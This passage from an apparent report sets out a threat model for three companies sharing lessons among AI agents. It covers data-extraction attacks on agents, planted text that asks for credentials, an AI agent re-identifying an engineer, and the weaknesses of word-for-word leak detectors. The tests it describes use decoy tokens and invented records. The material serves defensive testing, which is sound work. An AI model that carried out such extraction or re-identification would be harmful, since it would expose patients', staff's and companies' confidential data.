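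Some of the best results above come from detectors that would miss a paraphrase. Wang and colleagues searched for planted facts word for word and had a model look for rewordings in only a random fifth of the probes. Shim and colleagues also ran a small test of FlowSeal on real Gmail and Notion accounts, where one of their attacks extracted 34.7 per cent of the facts from an agent with an older defence and none from one with FlowSeal. That test counted only facts that appeared word for word. Such a search works well for a passport number, but it would miss a figure reworded as "roughly fifty thousand".

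The companies can measure *d* by writing 100 lessons that each contain a known leak in different words, mixing them with harmless lessons, and counting how many of the 100 the detector finds.

### The threat model for A, B and C

The three companies can complete their threat model with these protections and tests. A model acts as the observer in 1,000 trials for the rows with percentages, and the companies run at least 3,000 varied probes for the rows about planted data.

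| Interest | Adversary | Protection | Test | Residual risk | Result that stops the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plans to buy a rival | B, C, the memory's host and the testing firm, pooling what they know | A leaves out the load figure; B keeps lessons from the testing firm | Runs with and without the plan; the observer knows both firms' sizes | Having the fix at all suggests heavy load | The observer is right in over 55% of trials (chance: 50%) |
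| B runs version 3 | A, C and the host, combining a year of questions | B downloads notes for all versions; all companies refuse to discuss security holes; one budget covers all related answers | A simulated year of B's messages, with B on version 2, 3 or 4 | B's remaining questions still carry weak hints | The observer names the version in over 38% of trials (chance: 33%) |
| A and C work together | B and the firm that hosts their servers | Hourly dummy messages; C never forwards A's text | Runs with and without the cooperation, including message times | Similar style or matching knowledge | The observer is right in over 55% of trials |
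| B's engineer caused the outage | A, C, the host and a future employer's AI agent | Fixed fields instead of a narrative; her preferences stay in her own memory | An agent with web search tries to pick her out of 20 invented engineers | Anyone who knows B's small team can guess | The agent picks her in over 8% of trials (chance: 5%) |
| The hospital is C's client | A, B and the host | C leaves out sample logs and client details; the hospital's assistant stays out of the exchange | Runs with a hospital or a shop as the client, plus a planted client name | C's interest in access logs suggests a client with sensitive records | The name appears outside C, or the observer is right in over 55% of trials |
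| Patients' records, hospital staff's access logs, salaries on A's payrolls | Everyone without a right to them | No exchange; the assistant that writes lessons can't open these records | Invented records in the real storage format; a search of every channel | An employee copies a record by hand | One planted record turns up where it doesn't belong |
| Passwords and access keys | Any peer, the host, and authors of planted text | A broker holds them; tokens expire after ten minutes; a scanner checks outgoing text | Decoy tokens that raise an alarm when used; peers that ask for them | An employee pastes a password into a task | One decoy leaves its company |

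The companies choose the percentages, which are not established standards. With 1,000 trials, an observer that was only guessing would almost never exceed them, but one with a slight real advantage could stay below them. The companies have to accept that advantage as part of the residual risk. The hospital should decide for its own row and its patients' records.

A leaked patient record or password should stop the whole exchange until the companies find the cause. For the other interests, suspending the kind of lesson that failed may be enough. The companies should write down these consequences before the first test. Otherwise, if the observer is right 57 per cent of the time, the three companies will be tempted to accept that as close enough to 50 because they are eager to start.
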